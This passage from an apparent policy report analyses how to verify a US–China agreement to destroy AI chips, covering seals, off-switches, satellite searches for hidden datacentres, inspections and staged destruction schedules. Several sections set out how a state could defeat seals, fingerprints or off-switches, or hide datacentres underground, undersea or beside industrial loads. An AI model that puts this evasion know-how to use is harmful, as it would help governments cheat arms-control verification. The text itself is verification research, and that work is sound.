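| Expiring licences | In use for optional processor features, but not for AI chips at scale | Yes, because the chip stays locked when somebody turns it on |

Seals are the most mature of these technologies, but they have done badly in tests by people trying to defeat them. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years attacking commercial and government seals and found ways past nearly every design it tried, often within minutes and with cheap tools. In many cases the attacker opened and reclosed the seal without leaving signs that an ordinary inspector would notice. Inspectors do better if they compare each seal closely with an earlier record, as with the glitter seals described above, and if attackers cannot practise on spare copies.

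Electronic seals can help people detect tampering sooner. One type passes light through a loop of optical fibre and records when somebody cuts it. Banks' security modules go further. They have a fine mesh around their circuits and erase their keys if the mesh breaks. A similar cover would be hard to fit to an H100, which can draw 700 watts and needs constant cooling. Engineers would have to let coolant through without leaving room for a probe.

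A fingerprint would let inspectors recognise a chip even if somebody copied its serial number. Electronic fingerprints use tiny differences that appear during manufacture, such as whether each memory cell tends to start as a 0 or a 1 when the chip is switched on. Factories can't easily produce two chips with the same pattern, but researchers have defeated several types of fingerprint. They beat some by training software to predict a chip's responses, and others by reading the pattern with laboratory equipment and reproducing it on another chip. These attacks took skill, but a government would have many people skilled enough to carry them out.

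Inspectors could instead identify a chip by photographing the microscopic texture of its package or circuit board. This works with the power off and without running the owner's software, so it suits chips waiting to be destroyed. However, inspectors would have to take the server apart to photograph the right spot, and heat, cleaning or fresh thermal paste might change the surface. Tests would need to measure how many genuine chips fail to match their original photographs after a year in a hot server. Even a 0.5% failure rate would mean 500 false alarms at a site with 100,000 chips.

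An off-switch would limit the use of a chip that inspectors had lost track of. The usual design is a licence that expires after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, when the chip stops working unless it has received a new signed licence. A cheater who kept a chip from contacting anybody would therefore eventually lose the use of it. A stolen chip might still provide up to 90 days of computation, so a shorter licence would be safer, but it would also cause more trouble if the licensing system failed.

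Programmers have already defeated a simpler restriction on an Nvidia chip. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, designed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and independent programmers found a complete bypass the following year. Nvidia meant the limit to discourage miners, and a serious off-switch would be better protected. But a national intelligence agency trying to defeat it would be far more capable than those programmers, with a much larger budget and the ability to spend years studying chips in its own laboratories.

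Off-switches would come too late for most of the chips an early treaty would cover, because the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 do not have them. A firmware update would work only if the owner installed it and could not reverse it. For new chips, the American and Chinese governments could require that both of them sign every licence, so that neither could secretly license its own hidden chips. But each government could then shut down the other's datacentres by refusing to sign. A country that feared this would have a strong reason to keep some chips without the switch.

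## Finding undeclared datacentres from outside

Location checks and off-switches do nothing about chips that a side never declared. But hidden chips are useful only when they run, which takes power and produces heat. Running 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Another country could look for the power lines and cooling equipment from space, or learn about the site from suppliers and employees. Most public studies have measured datacentres that their owners had already announced, which is much easier than finding a secret one.

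### What satellites showed at Ajman and Colossus

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers datacentres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW) and examines two sites using ordinary photographic images. In images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, an analyst can look for a large building with a flat, pale roof, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big circular fans. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

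The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna announced a 100 MW datacentre in October 2024. Images from May 2024 showed fenced construction yards at the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still seemed incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had promised to open the site by September 2025, but later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

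The second site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 GPUs. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, one of them 150 MW. A third looked about as big as that one, so FAS inferred that it could also supply 150 MW, and the utility's later figures matched this estimate. Photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, and FAS says xAI had permission for 15 at the time. After public complaints, xAI removed some, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

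Analysts can also count the cooling towers and chillers and estimate how much heat they could remove. For Colossus, this gave about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough for about 140,000 to 360,000 H100s.

The images could not show the chips or how fast the fans were turning. Some of Amazon's datacentres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and clouds can hide a site for weeks. FAS considers such imagery poorly suited to finding datacentres from scratch, because even very large ones can look like other industrial buildings. Smaller ones may occupy existing offices or factories.

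Building a large datacentre usually takes 18 to 30 months, which gives analysts many chances to spot it in satellite images. Converting an existing building can be much faster. xAI put the first part of Colossus in a former appliance factory and had it running in 122 days.

Searching a whole country is also expensive for anyone who has to buy satellite images. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over China would cost at least $144 million. Governments have their own satellites and could begin with places that have enough electricity for a datacentre.

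### Sizing Huawei's Horinger site

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four completed buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

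Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured ghosts around the fans, a sign that the blades were turning while the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, the first working building to June 2025 and the third to August 2026. After allowing for empty racks, it estimates that the three buildings use 170 MW.

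To estimate the number of chips from power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chip models it had sold about four months earlier. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is 105,000 H100e wide, more than half of what China would have kept if it had destroyed 90% of its stock at the end of 2025.

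The assumption about chip models is reasonable for a site that Huawei advertises, but a cheater could exploit it. The same 170 MW could run about 130,000 smuggled H100s, or enough Blackwells to match about 200,000 H100s. Outside observers could therefore measure the site's electrical power correctly and still underestimate its computing power by a factor of 2.5.

Huawei also made no effort to hide Horinger. Officials held a ceremony when land clearing began, and a local government announced that the fourth building was complete. Cottier and Bye searched China's main datacentre hubs and found only two other AI sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Their search is good evidence about large, ordinary-looking datacentres in places known for them, but a government hiding a datacentre would probably build it elsewhere.

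### How much electricity hidden chips need

Scher and Thiergart estimate that servers containing 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Cooling adds about 8% at an efficient site, which brings the total to 140 MW, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

Newer chips need less power for the same computation. A Blackwell B200 and its share of the server draw about 2.1 kilowatts but do the work of 2.5 H100s. Huawei's chips need much more power for the same computation. The table applies the same 8% for cooling to each chip.

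| Chips | Power per H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 140 MW | 700 MW |
| B200 | 0.9 kW | 90 MW | 450 MW |
| Huawei chips at Horinger | 2.3 kW | 230 MW | 1,130 MW |

SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI datacentre, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power and draws nearly 1,000 MW. That is about 0.9 kilowatts per H100e, which fits the Blackwell figure. A side that wanted to hide computing power would therefore declare its Huawei chips and hide its Blackwells. Later generations of chips will probably be even easier to hide.

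A load of 140 MW is about 0.01% of China's electricity use, so nobody could spot it in national statistics. It would be obvious at a local substation, unless the datacentre shared its supply with a larger user. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 770 MW day and night. A 90 MW datacentre on the same supply would add 12%, and the smelter's owner could blame the extra on inefficient equipment.

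A side could also avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Gas turbines are cheaper, but they pollute the air. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, detected nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. TEMPO measures the air over the contiguous United States every hour in blocks of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. It could help China look for unexplained power plants in the United States, though a plume does not show what the electricity is used for.

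A datacentre needs transformers, chillers, backup generators and network switches as well as chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private records to look for hidden sites. Many more factories make chillers than AI chips, so these records would be most useful when several purchases pointed to the same address. Like chip invoices, the records would be more trustworthy if the supplier was abroad.

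### Small, underground and undersea sites

The 140 MW could be used at one site, 14 sites of 10 MW, or 140 sites of 1 MW with about 700 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection becomes much harder below about 10 MW, because the cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a datacentre from other buildings. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacentres above that size worldwide. Fourteen more would be hard to notice among them, and a 1 MW site could be mistaken for a small factory.

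Splitting the chips across many sites slows the training of a single model, because the links between buildings carry less data than the links inside them, though Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at training this way. Running finished models doesn't require links between sites. Splitting chips to avoid satellites also raises the risk from whistleblowers, because more people know about the sites. If one large site needs 500 people, 140 small ones need 1,400 in total, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting their site in a given year (the invented figure used earlier), then the chance of at least one report a year rises from 39% with the large site to 75% with the small ones.

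Putting a datacentre underground hides the building but not the heat. Removing 140 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C would take about 3.3 cubic metres of water a second, the flow of a small river. Evaporating the water instead would use about 5,000 tonnes a day. The builders would also have to dispose of the excavated rock, unless they used an old mine or an existing military tunnel. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to tell a datacentre from other tunnels.

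The sea is a better place to get rid of heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers sealed pods of servers on the seabed. It cites an earlier study in which satellites tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant. But that plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and releases roughly twice that amount as heat, all from one point near the surface. A 140 MW datacentre would release about 1% as much heat. Deep, scattered pods in rough water would warm the surface even less, so a cheater would have good reason to build them that way.

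Somebody would still have to ship the pods out, lower them and connect a power cable. Photographic and radar satellites can detect the ships and the work on shore, and underwater microphones might pick up noise from the pods' machinery. On land, the commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can map heat in 3.5-metre pixels. FAS thinks that is probably detailed enough to show useful signs of a datacentre, but has not tested this.

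None of these methods would find chips in storage. Outside monitoring therefore makes hidden chips harder to use, but it does not stop a side from storing them in case the agreement collapses.

### The AI 2040 estimate of a covert project

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* is a rare attempt to estimate how much computing power a government could hide. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and most chips stay in use in monitored datacentres. One branch follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million by then.

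The scenario's supplement on covert projects gives a wider range. It assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. It gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. One reader noted a median of 1.5 million H100e, three times the figure in the branch. A member of the team replied that the median did not account for the chance that somebody would discover the project.

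The small percentages depend mostly on tracing chips through sales records. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in giant datacentres and customer records lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large datacentres that countries could declare.

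Smuggling gives some reason to doubt these figures. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had taken 660,000 H100e to China by the end of 2025. That is 3.3% of the world's stock, more than twice the top of the supplement's range. As far as anyone knows, no government helped them. The supplement assumes that American enforcement will be much better by the time of the deal, and inspectors might find many of the smuggled chips. If enforcement stayed as it was in 2025, the range would be too low.

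Measuring hidden chips as a share of the world's total also understates the problem for an agreement to destroy chips. If China held a tenth of the world's 200 million H100e, roughly its share at the end of 2025, then 500,000 hidden H100e would be 2.5% of its own stock. By the undercount formula, China would have about 23% more than its target after a 90% cut. With 1.5 million hidden, it would have 68% more.

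**Objections and replies.** One reader asked why the secret project takes more than ten years to reach superintelligence when the agreement stops everyone about a year short of it. The team replied that computing power drives progress, and the project has far less than the leading developers did. The plan also has the world improve AI mainly by adding chips, because a secret project can copy published algorithms but not chips. This reply depends on the rest of the world keeping its chips. In the scenario, the world has 400 times as many as the secret project. That ratio would fall to about 40 if everyone else destroyed 90% of their chips, and to about four if they destroyed 99%.

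Another reader thought that 1.5 million H100e might be enough to run a huge number of human-level minds, since some estimates put the brain's computing power at about one petaflop. Such estimates vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to write the software. But the gap is real, because the hidden computing power is harmless only if a dangerous AI needs more than that.

A third reader proposed destroying a large part of the world's chips along with the factories that make them. A member of the team thought this might be as good as the scenario's plan or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give little advantage in the scenario, might give a decisive one if nobody else had many. The reader was less concerned, and thought spies would have an over 70% chance of uncovering such a project. The reader also expected most of the hidden chips to break within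 about five years, but at Meta's fault rate of 9% a year, 62% would still work after five years even if every fault destroyed a chip.

The same reader doubted that governments frightened enough to scrap their chips would want to cheat. Someone else replied that each country would still gain from being the only one with powerful AI, even if it feared the technology. The same government could include some officials who were too frightened to cheat and others who wanted that advantage.

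### From a suspicion to an inspection

Secret nuclear sites show the value of combining several kinds of evidence. Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert in the 2000s, disguised the building and ran the cooling water through buried pipes to the Euphrates. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. In 2007, photographs from a human source showed the reactor inside, and Israel bombed it that September.

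A search for datacentres would probably also begin with a long list of possible sites. Suppose that one hidden datacentre is among 1,000 buildings with enough power and cooling, and that satellite analysis flags 90% of hidden datacentres and 5% of innocent buildings. It would flag about 50 innocent buildings and probably the real one. Checking them all could take two and a half years at the 20 challenge inspections a year that the MIRI draft allows. If a second, unrelated source were equally accurate, only two or three innocent buildings would be flagged by both, and inspectors could visit those within weeks. However, at least one source would miss the hidden datacentre about 19% of the time, so inspecting only the buildings that both flag saves inspections but misses more datacentres.

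Whistleblowers can shorten the list much faster, because an electrician who has worked at a site can give its address. Scher and Thiergart think human sources, including leaks, spies and formal interviews, could be ready to use in less than a year. Interviewers could ask companies where their datacentre engineers had gone, since missing experts can be a sign of a secret project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

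Once a government had a specific address, a challenge inspection might go like this:

1. The requesting side names the site and starts watching it by satellite.
2. The host opens it within 24 hours and lets nothing large leave in the meantime.
3. Inspectors measure the incoming power lines, look for generators and check the cooling equipment.
4. If the site has more power or cooling than its declared use explains, they search the building, including for hidden rooms.
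5. If the host refuses at any stage, the treaty presumes that the site holds as many chips as its power supply could run.

Measuring the power supply first would help protect military secrets. If a base could draw only 2 MW, it could not be running 100,000 H100e, and inspectors would not need to enter its most sensitive rooms. They would still need another way to rule out stored chips.

The host might use the 24 hours to empty the building. A stock of 100,000 H100e in Blackwells would take perhaps 60 lorry loads to move. Workers might be able to do that in a day, but satellites could photograph the lorries, and the substation and cooling plant would still be there. A host with a 1 MW site would need only a lorry or two, and could explain the remaining equipment more easily.

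The agreement also has to prevent a veto from blocking inspections, which the MIRI draft would not do. The 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections suggests that the number of visits would also be hard to negotiate. One compromise is to give each side a fixed number of visits that the other cannot refuse, and to require a stated reason for any more.

### Combining the chances of detection

If several methods work independently, the chance that at least one finds a hidden site is

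P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where each p is one method's chance of success in a year. Suppose that satellites have a 30% chance, power and purchasing records 20%, spies and intercepted messages 30%, and whistleblowers 20%. These numbers are invented, and none of them is impressive alone. Together they give a 69% chance in the first year and 97% over three years.

Independence is a generous assumption, however. A government that was good at hiding the building would probably also be good at falsifying the grid data, choosing loyal staff and keeping them off the telephone. Suppose that half of all secret projects are careful, and each method has only a 5% chance a year against them. The other half are careless, and the chances against them are 55%, 35%, 55% and 35%. Each method's average chance is the same as before, but the combined results are lower:

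| | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent methods | 69% | 97% |
| Careless projects | 91% | over 99% |
| Careful projects | 19% | 46% |
| Average of careless and careful | 55% | 73% |

In this model, a project has a 27% chance of staying undetected for three years, nine times the 3% calculated by treating the methods as independent. Adding a fifth method would help little if the same precautions defeated it too. A side would do better to choose methods such as its own satellites, records from foreign suppliers, and interviews with people who have left the country, because the host cannot defeat them all at once.

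Evidence that a site exists can also be less independent than it looks. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended largely on one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose story was false. If a satellite analyst flags a building because of a tip, and the informant's handlers then cite the analyst as confirmation, the two governments may be arguing over a single unconfirmed tip.

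Dependence can also help the searcher, who can use a tip to decide where to point the satellites. But years without a discovery would be less reassuring than they seemed, because in the model above a project that had gone undetected for three years would almost certainly be one of the careful ones, with a 19% chance of being found in the fourth year.

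## Designing and checking a staged destruction schedule

After counting and guarding a side's chips and searching for hidden ones, inspectors would still have to watch the destruction itself. The two governments would probably destroy their chips in stages, because each would want proof that the other was keeping pace before it scrapped most of its own. Nobody has tried this with AI chips, so the case for any particular schedule rests on arithmetic, one draft treaty and arguments about why such agreements hold or fail.

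### Destroying one batch

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets owners destroy AI chips only under supervision and by approved methods, and requires a destruction certificate afterwards. It leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written. A procedure for one batch might go like this:

1. Inspectors arrive and choose racks from the register.
2. The operator disconnects those racks from all outside networks and runs a timed test on every chip, using random inputs that the inspectors supply.
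3. Inspectors seal the racks and go with them to a shredder, preferably on the same site.
4. They retest a random sample of chips just before shredding.
5. Workers remove the heat sinks. Inspectors scan every serial number and weigh the batch.
6. The shredder breaks up each chip's processor, memory and circuit board.
7. Inspectors weigh the remains and keep a sample. Both sides sign the certificate and strike the serial numbers from the register.

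The timed test is the main protection against dummies. Each chip would have to fill its memory with random data, do a long calculation on it and return the answer before a deadline that only a working chip of that model could meet. A dummy that passed would need to be about as powerful as the chip it replaced, so the owner would gain nothing from the swap. Disconnecting the rack stops the operator from sending the work to real chips elsewhere. However, the test shows only that a chip is at least as powerful as the registered model. An owner could slow a powerful chip down with software and register it as a weaker model, so inspectors would also need to compare the hardware with the maker's drawings.

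Testing chips in their racks saves time because thousands can run at once, but someone could swap them before they reach the shredder. The second test checks for such swaps. As with the rack checks, a sample of about 300 chips would probably include at least one dummy if 1% of the chips were dummies.

The shredder has to cut finely, because a stack of high-bandwidth memory is only about a centimetre across and someone could salvage whole stacks from two-centimetre pieces. Limiting pieces to a few millimetres would prevent this. The US National Security Agency requires 2-millimetre pieces when it destroys classified solid-state drives, but that rule is meant to protect data, and a chip stops working long before it is in pieces that small.

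Weighing is a cruder check. Suppose 1,000 stripped modules weigh 500 kg (an invented figure) and the debris weighs 495 kg. The missing 5 kg could be dust or ten stolen modules. Weighing would therefore reveal only a large theft between the scanner and the shredder, and inspectors would need cameras to detect a small one.

Destroying the chips fast enough should not be a problem. If the United States had 15 million H100e and destroyed 22.5% of them in three months, it would scrap about 1.35 million chips, assuming they were all Blackwell B200s. If the work were spread over 150 sites, each would destroy about 100 chips a day.

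### Junk offered first

Owners would prefer to destroy their least powerful chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 B200s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, and 100,000 older A100s, each equivalent to about 0.32. If it had to destroy 22.5% of its chips by number, it could scrap 45,000 A100s and lose only about 5% of its computing power. If the 22.5% applied to computing power instead, scrapping every A100 would meet only about half the requirement, and the company would also have to destroy about 12,600 B200s.

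A rule that weights chips by computing power needs an agreed formula. Scher and colleagues multiply a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each input. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, and any other chip's score divided by 15,840 is its value in H100e. The formula leaves out memory, which they accept matters, but less than arithmetic. That is defensible for their purpose of limiting training, but in a destruction agreement the formula would undervalue the memory-rich H20s, so China would keep them.

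The agreement could instead require both sides to destroy the same percentage of each chip model. If each side destroys 22.5% of its H100s, 22.5% of its H20s and 22.5% of its Ascend 910Cs, neither can destroy its least capable models first, and the two governments don't have to agree on the value of an Ascend relative to other chips. This works only for percentage cuts, because a limit on final totals still requires the table of values.

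A destruction quota needs a separate rule for dead chips, because the draft counts them as working chips and an owner would get full credit for shredding scrap. The register could list dead chips separately, and owners could shred all of them in the first stage for no credit. An owner who listed a working chip as dead would then lose it without earning credit. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give private owners a reason to hand them over.

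### A schedule for two unequal sides

Suppose side A has 100 units of computing power and side B has 20. They agree to destroy 90% of what they declared in four equal stages, each worth 22.5% of the original declaration, and to stop making new chips. If both are honest, A ends with 10 units and B with 2, so A keeps its 5:1 lead.

If B hides 5% of its stock, or 1 unit, it declares 19, destroys 17.1 and ends with 1.9 declared units plus the hidden one, or 2.9. A's lead falls from 5:1 to about 3.4:1. If A hides 5% instead, it declares 95 units and keeps 9.5 of them plus the 5 hidden ones, or 14.5. Its lead over B, which has 2, rises to 7.25:1. A's hidden units alone outnumber the 2 units B is allowed to keep.

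The table shows A's lead after each stage. The last column gives the largest undeclared share that would leave a side within 10% of its target, calculated with the undercount formula from the chapter on chip counts.

| Declared chips destroyed | Honest totals (A, B) | A's lead if B hides 5% | A's lead if A hides 5% | Largest tolerable undeclared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 77.5, 15.5 | 4.9:1 | 5.1:1 | 34% |
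| 45% | 55, 11 | 4.8:1 | 5.2:1 | 12% |
| 67.5% | 32.5, 6.5 | 4.5:1 | 5.5:1 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10, 2 | 3.4:1 | 7.25:1 | 1.1% |

By the end of the first stage, the same cheating has made little difference. Even a side that left a third of its chips out of its declaration would still be within 10% of its target. The final stage accounts for more than two-thirds of the change in A's lead, whichever side cheats.

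A side that leaves 5% undeclared stays within 10% of its target until the cut reaches two-thirds. The accuracy Greenblatt expects of intelligence agencies would therefore support the first two stages comfortably and most of the third, but not the fourth.

Stages of equal size are therefore not equally risky. The two sides could make the later stages smaller by destroying 44% of what remains at each stage, which would take A from 100 units to about 56, 32, 18 and then 10. If A hid 5%, its lead would grow more evenly, to 5.2, 5.5, 6.2 and 7.25. The final stage would remove 8 of A's units instead of 22.5, so both governments could stop and think when mistakes had become most dangerous. The drawback is that the first stage would be twice as large, at a time when inspectors have no experience. A trial run with 1% of the chips would give them some experience beforehand.

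The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that hidden chips are as useful as declared ones, although hidden chips may have to sit in small, scattered sites or stay switched off. It also assumes that an AI advantage is proportional to computing power, which would be wrong if a dangerous project needed some minimum amount. If that minimum were 4 units, A's 5 hidden units would be enough and B's 1 would not, whatever happened to the ratio.

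### Percentages, ceilings and equal amounts

Governments could also agree that both sides will end with the same total computing power, or that each will destroy the same amount. The table compares these rules for the same two sides.

| Rule | A destroys | B destroys | Final totals (A, B) | If A hides 5% | If B hides 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages (90%) | 90 | 18 | 10, 2 | 14.5, 2 | 10, 2.9 |
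| Equal final totals (10 each) | 90 | 10 | 10, 10 | 15, 10 | 10, 11 |
| Equal amounts (18 each) | 18 | 18 | 82, 2 | 82, 2 | 82, 2 |

Cutting both stockpiles by the same percentage preserves A's lead, so B may see the deal as locking it into second place. A is unlikely to accept cuts to equal totals, which remove its lead, unless it expects to lose that lead anyway. Equal totals would make cheating less decisive, though, because B would have more chips left to match whatever A has hidden. Chip-for-chip cuts would turn a 5:1 lead into 41:1, so B could accept them only for a small first step, even though they are easy to present as fair.

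The last row of the table has the advantage that a side can't keep more chips by hiding some. If the treaty fixes the amount a side must destroy, every chip it hides leaves one fewer in its remaining declared stock. Negotiators could keep this advantage with unequal amounts, for example by requiring A to destroy 90 units and B 18, based on each side's estimate of the other's stock instead of the declarations. If A then hid 5 of its 100 units and declared only 95, it would still have to destroy 90 and would end with 10 in total. Half of those would be hidden, which is a problem, but A would have no more than the treaty intended. However, if the estimate was too high and A really had only 95 units, the same rule would leave it with 5, so A would demand the right to contest the figure before destruction began.

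The choice of rule also affects whether a side would want to stop halfway. With equal percentages, A's lead stays at 5:1 after every stage, so neither side gains by stalling. With equal final totals, A's lead would shrink from 5:1 to 4.4:1, 3.7:1, 2.6:1 and finally 1:1. A would have a reason to stall by disputing B's paperwork at every stage, and that reason would grow stronger each time.

### Keeping the two sides in step

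If A destroyed the full 90% of its chips before B began, B would have 20 units to A's 10 and could then leave the agreement. Destroying chips in stages limits this risk, but a single stage can still shift the balance considerably. In the fourth stage, A's lead would fall to 1.5:1 if A finished and B did nothing, and rise to 16:1 if the reverse happened.

The two sides could therefore split each stage into ten matched batches and destroy them simultaneously. Inspectors at each side's shredders would exchange serial numbers over a shared link, and neither side would start the next batch until both teams had confirmed the previous one. If B withheld its final batch, A's lead would be 4.1:1, and if A withheld its own, the lead would be 6.1:1. Either violation would hurt the other side, but not catastrophically.

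Switching the chips off before destroying them would also help. At the start of each stage, both sides would cut power to all the chips due for destruction, and inspectors would seal the connections. Scher and colleagues' draft already requires a verified shutdown for chips whose work inspectors cannot check. In a destruction schedule, a shutdown would take both sides' chips out of use on the same day, even if shredding them took three months. If one side failed to shut down its share, the other could turn its own chips back on after losing only a few weeks of work.

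Until the sealed chips were shredded, each side would be tempted to restart them. At the start of the fourth stage, A would have 10 units running and 22.5 under seal, so breaking the seals would more than triple its computing power within days. B could do the same on a smaller scale. The time between shutdown and shredding should therefore be short, especially towards the end.

Inspectors would have to certify each stage before the next could begin. They would count the shredded chips, which would be the easiest check, and confirm that nobody had added chips from the factories, that every missing serial number had been explained, and that the likely undeclared stock was below the level in the last column of the first table. A side could hand over every chip it owed and still fail the last of these checks if the other side's intelligence agencies had found signs of a hidden site.

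Pauses need a time limit, because a government that could withhold certification indefinitely could stall the agreement whenever it wanted and claim to be acting out of caution. One rule would allow either government to pause for 60 days, after which it must name the sites or serial numbers it is concerned about and accept an inspection as the way to resolve its objection. The 60-day figure is a guess, and the exact length matters less than ensuring that a complaint leads to an inspection that could settle it.

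### What the draft agreement's stages offer

Scher and colleagues' draft contains two staged plans, and neither destroys chips. One is the timetable for registering clusters described earlier. The other is a political sequence in six steps:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on AI, make limited declarations about their chips and begin research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on important AI systems and the location and capacity of datacentres, and warn each other before major training runs.
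3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it, if they have solved the problems.

Scher and colleagues describe this path as hypothetical and do not recommend it. Its main lesson for a destruction agreement is that much of the preparation requires little from either side. The confidential reports in the second step would be a rough baseline declaration, which each side could compare with its own intelligence for a year or two before either destroyed any chips.

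The registration timetable fits the destruction model surprisingly well. By day 10, authorities should know about every cluster above 1,000 H100e. Since most chips are in big facilities, that could be enough for a first cut that tolerates 34% undeclared. The third stage, which tolerates about 5%, could follow once clusters above 100 H100e were registered at day 100. The fourth would have to wait until at least year 2. This schedule looks optimistic for China because of smuggling. Smuggled chips may have made up a third of its stock at the end of 2025, so if China declared none of them, the first cut would be only just within the tolerance. The two sides also couldn't spread the destruction over two years while their fabs kept running, because at recent growth rates new chips would outweigh those destroyed.

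Scher and colleagues see one serious drawback to registering chips in stages, which is that states get more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret datacentres. If inspectors reached the small clusters only in year 2, an owner would have had two years to hide them. Staging the destruction is less dangerous, provided that monitoring starts everywhere as early as possible. If inspectors seal a chip in the first month, waiting until the twentieth month to destroy it does not make it easier to steal.

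### When a side misses a stage

A missed deadline calls for a different response than a secret stockpile, and the draft treaty's dispute procedure suits the missed deadline. A country with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the Executive Council can call for documents, hold closed technical meetings or order an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort.

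However, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. In practice the two governments would have to settle the matter between them, so a destruction agreement should state in advance what each may do without the other's consent. The steps might be these, with the longer time limits purely illustrative:

| Step | Time limit | Effect on the schedule |
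|---|---|---|
| Technical query | Reply in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | Destruction continues |
| Recount or site visit | Access within 24 hours | Next batch waits, with its chips switched off |
| Confirmed shortfall | 30 days to make it up | The other side may hold back a matching share |
| Deliberate evasion | Immediate | Both sides stop, and penalties apply |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | Remaining chips stay under inspection |

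Suppose B falls 1 unit short in the third stage and has 7.5 units left instead of 6.5. A could keep 5 of the units it was about to destroy, sealed and switched off, until B caught up. This would keep A's lead at 5:1 without A having to accuse B of bad faith, since B's shredder might have broken down.

Hidden chips need a penalty that makes hiding them a bad bet. Let G be what a side gains if nobody finds the chips, L what it loses if somebody does, and p the chance of discovery. Cheating has a negative expected value only if

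p > G ÷ (G + L)

If A hides 5 units and nobody finds them, it ends with 14.5 units instead of 10, so G is 4.5. If the only penalty is losing the hidden chips, A ends with 9.5, so L is 0.5 and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 90% to deter cheating. If A must also destroy 5 declared units, it ends with 4.5, so L rises to 5.5 and the chance only has to exceed 45%. In the invented detection model from the chapter on undeclared datacentres, other states found 46% of careful projects within three years, so the doubled penalty would only just deter a careful cheater. It would not deter one that kept its chips in storage, where they are harder to find.

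If a side expels inspectors or restarts sealed chips, the other should be free to suspend its own obligations the same day, because an open breakout would leave no time to wait five days for an explanation. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100e could complete the largest training run their draft allows, 10²⁴ operations, in 1.2 days. A run of that size would probably be harmless, but if A's 100 units represent 15 million H100e, its 5 hidden units are 750,000 H100e. At the same rate, those could complete a run a thousand times larger in about 16 days.

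The draft also allows a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice, but only after it has given up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or disabled them under supervision. This would make leaving pointless for any country that complied. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite UN sanctions. A country determined to leave would presumably keep its fabs. Destroying chips and fabs beforehand offers better protection than any exit clause, since Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

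### Why a side would stay
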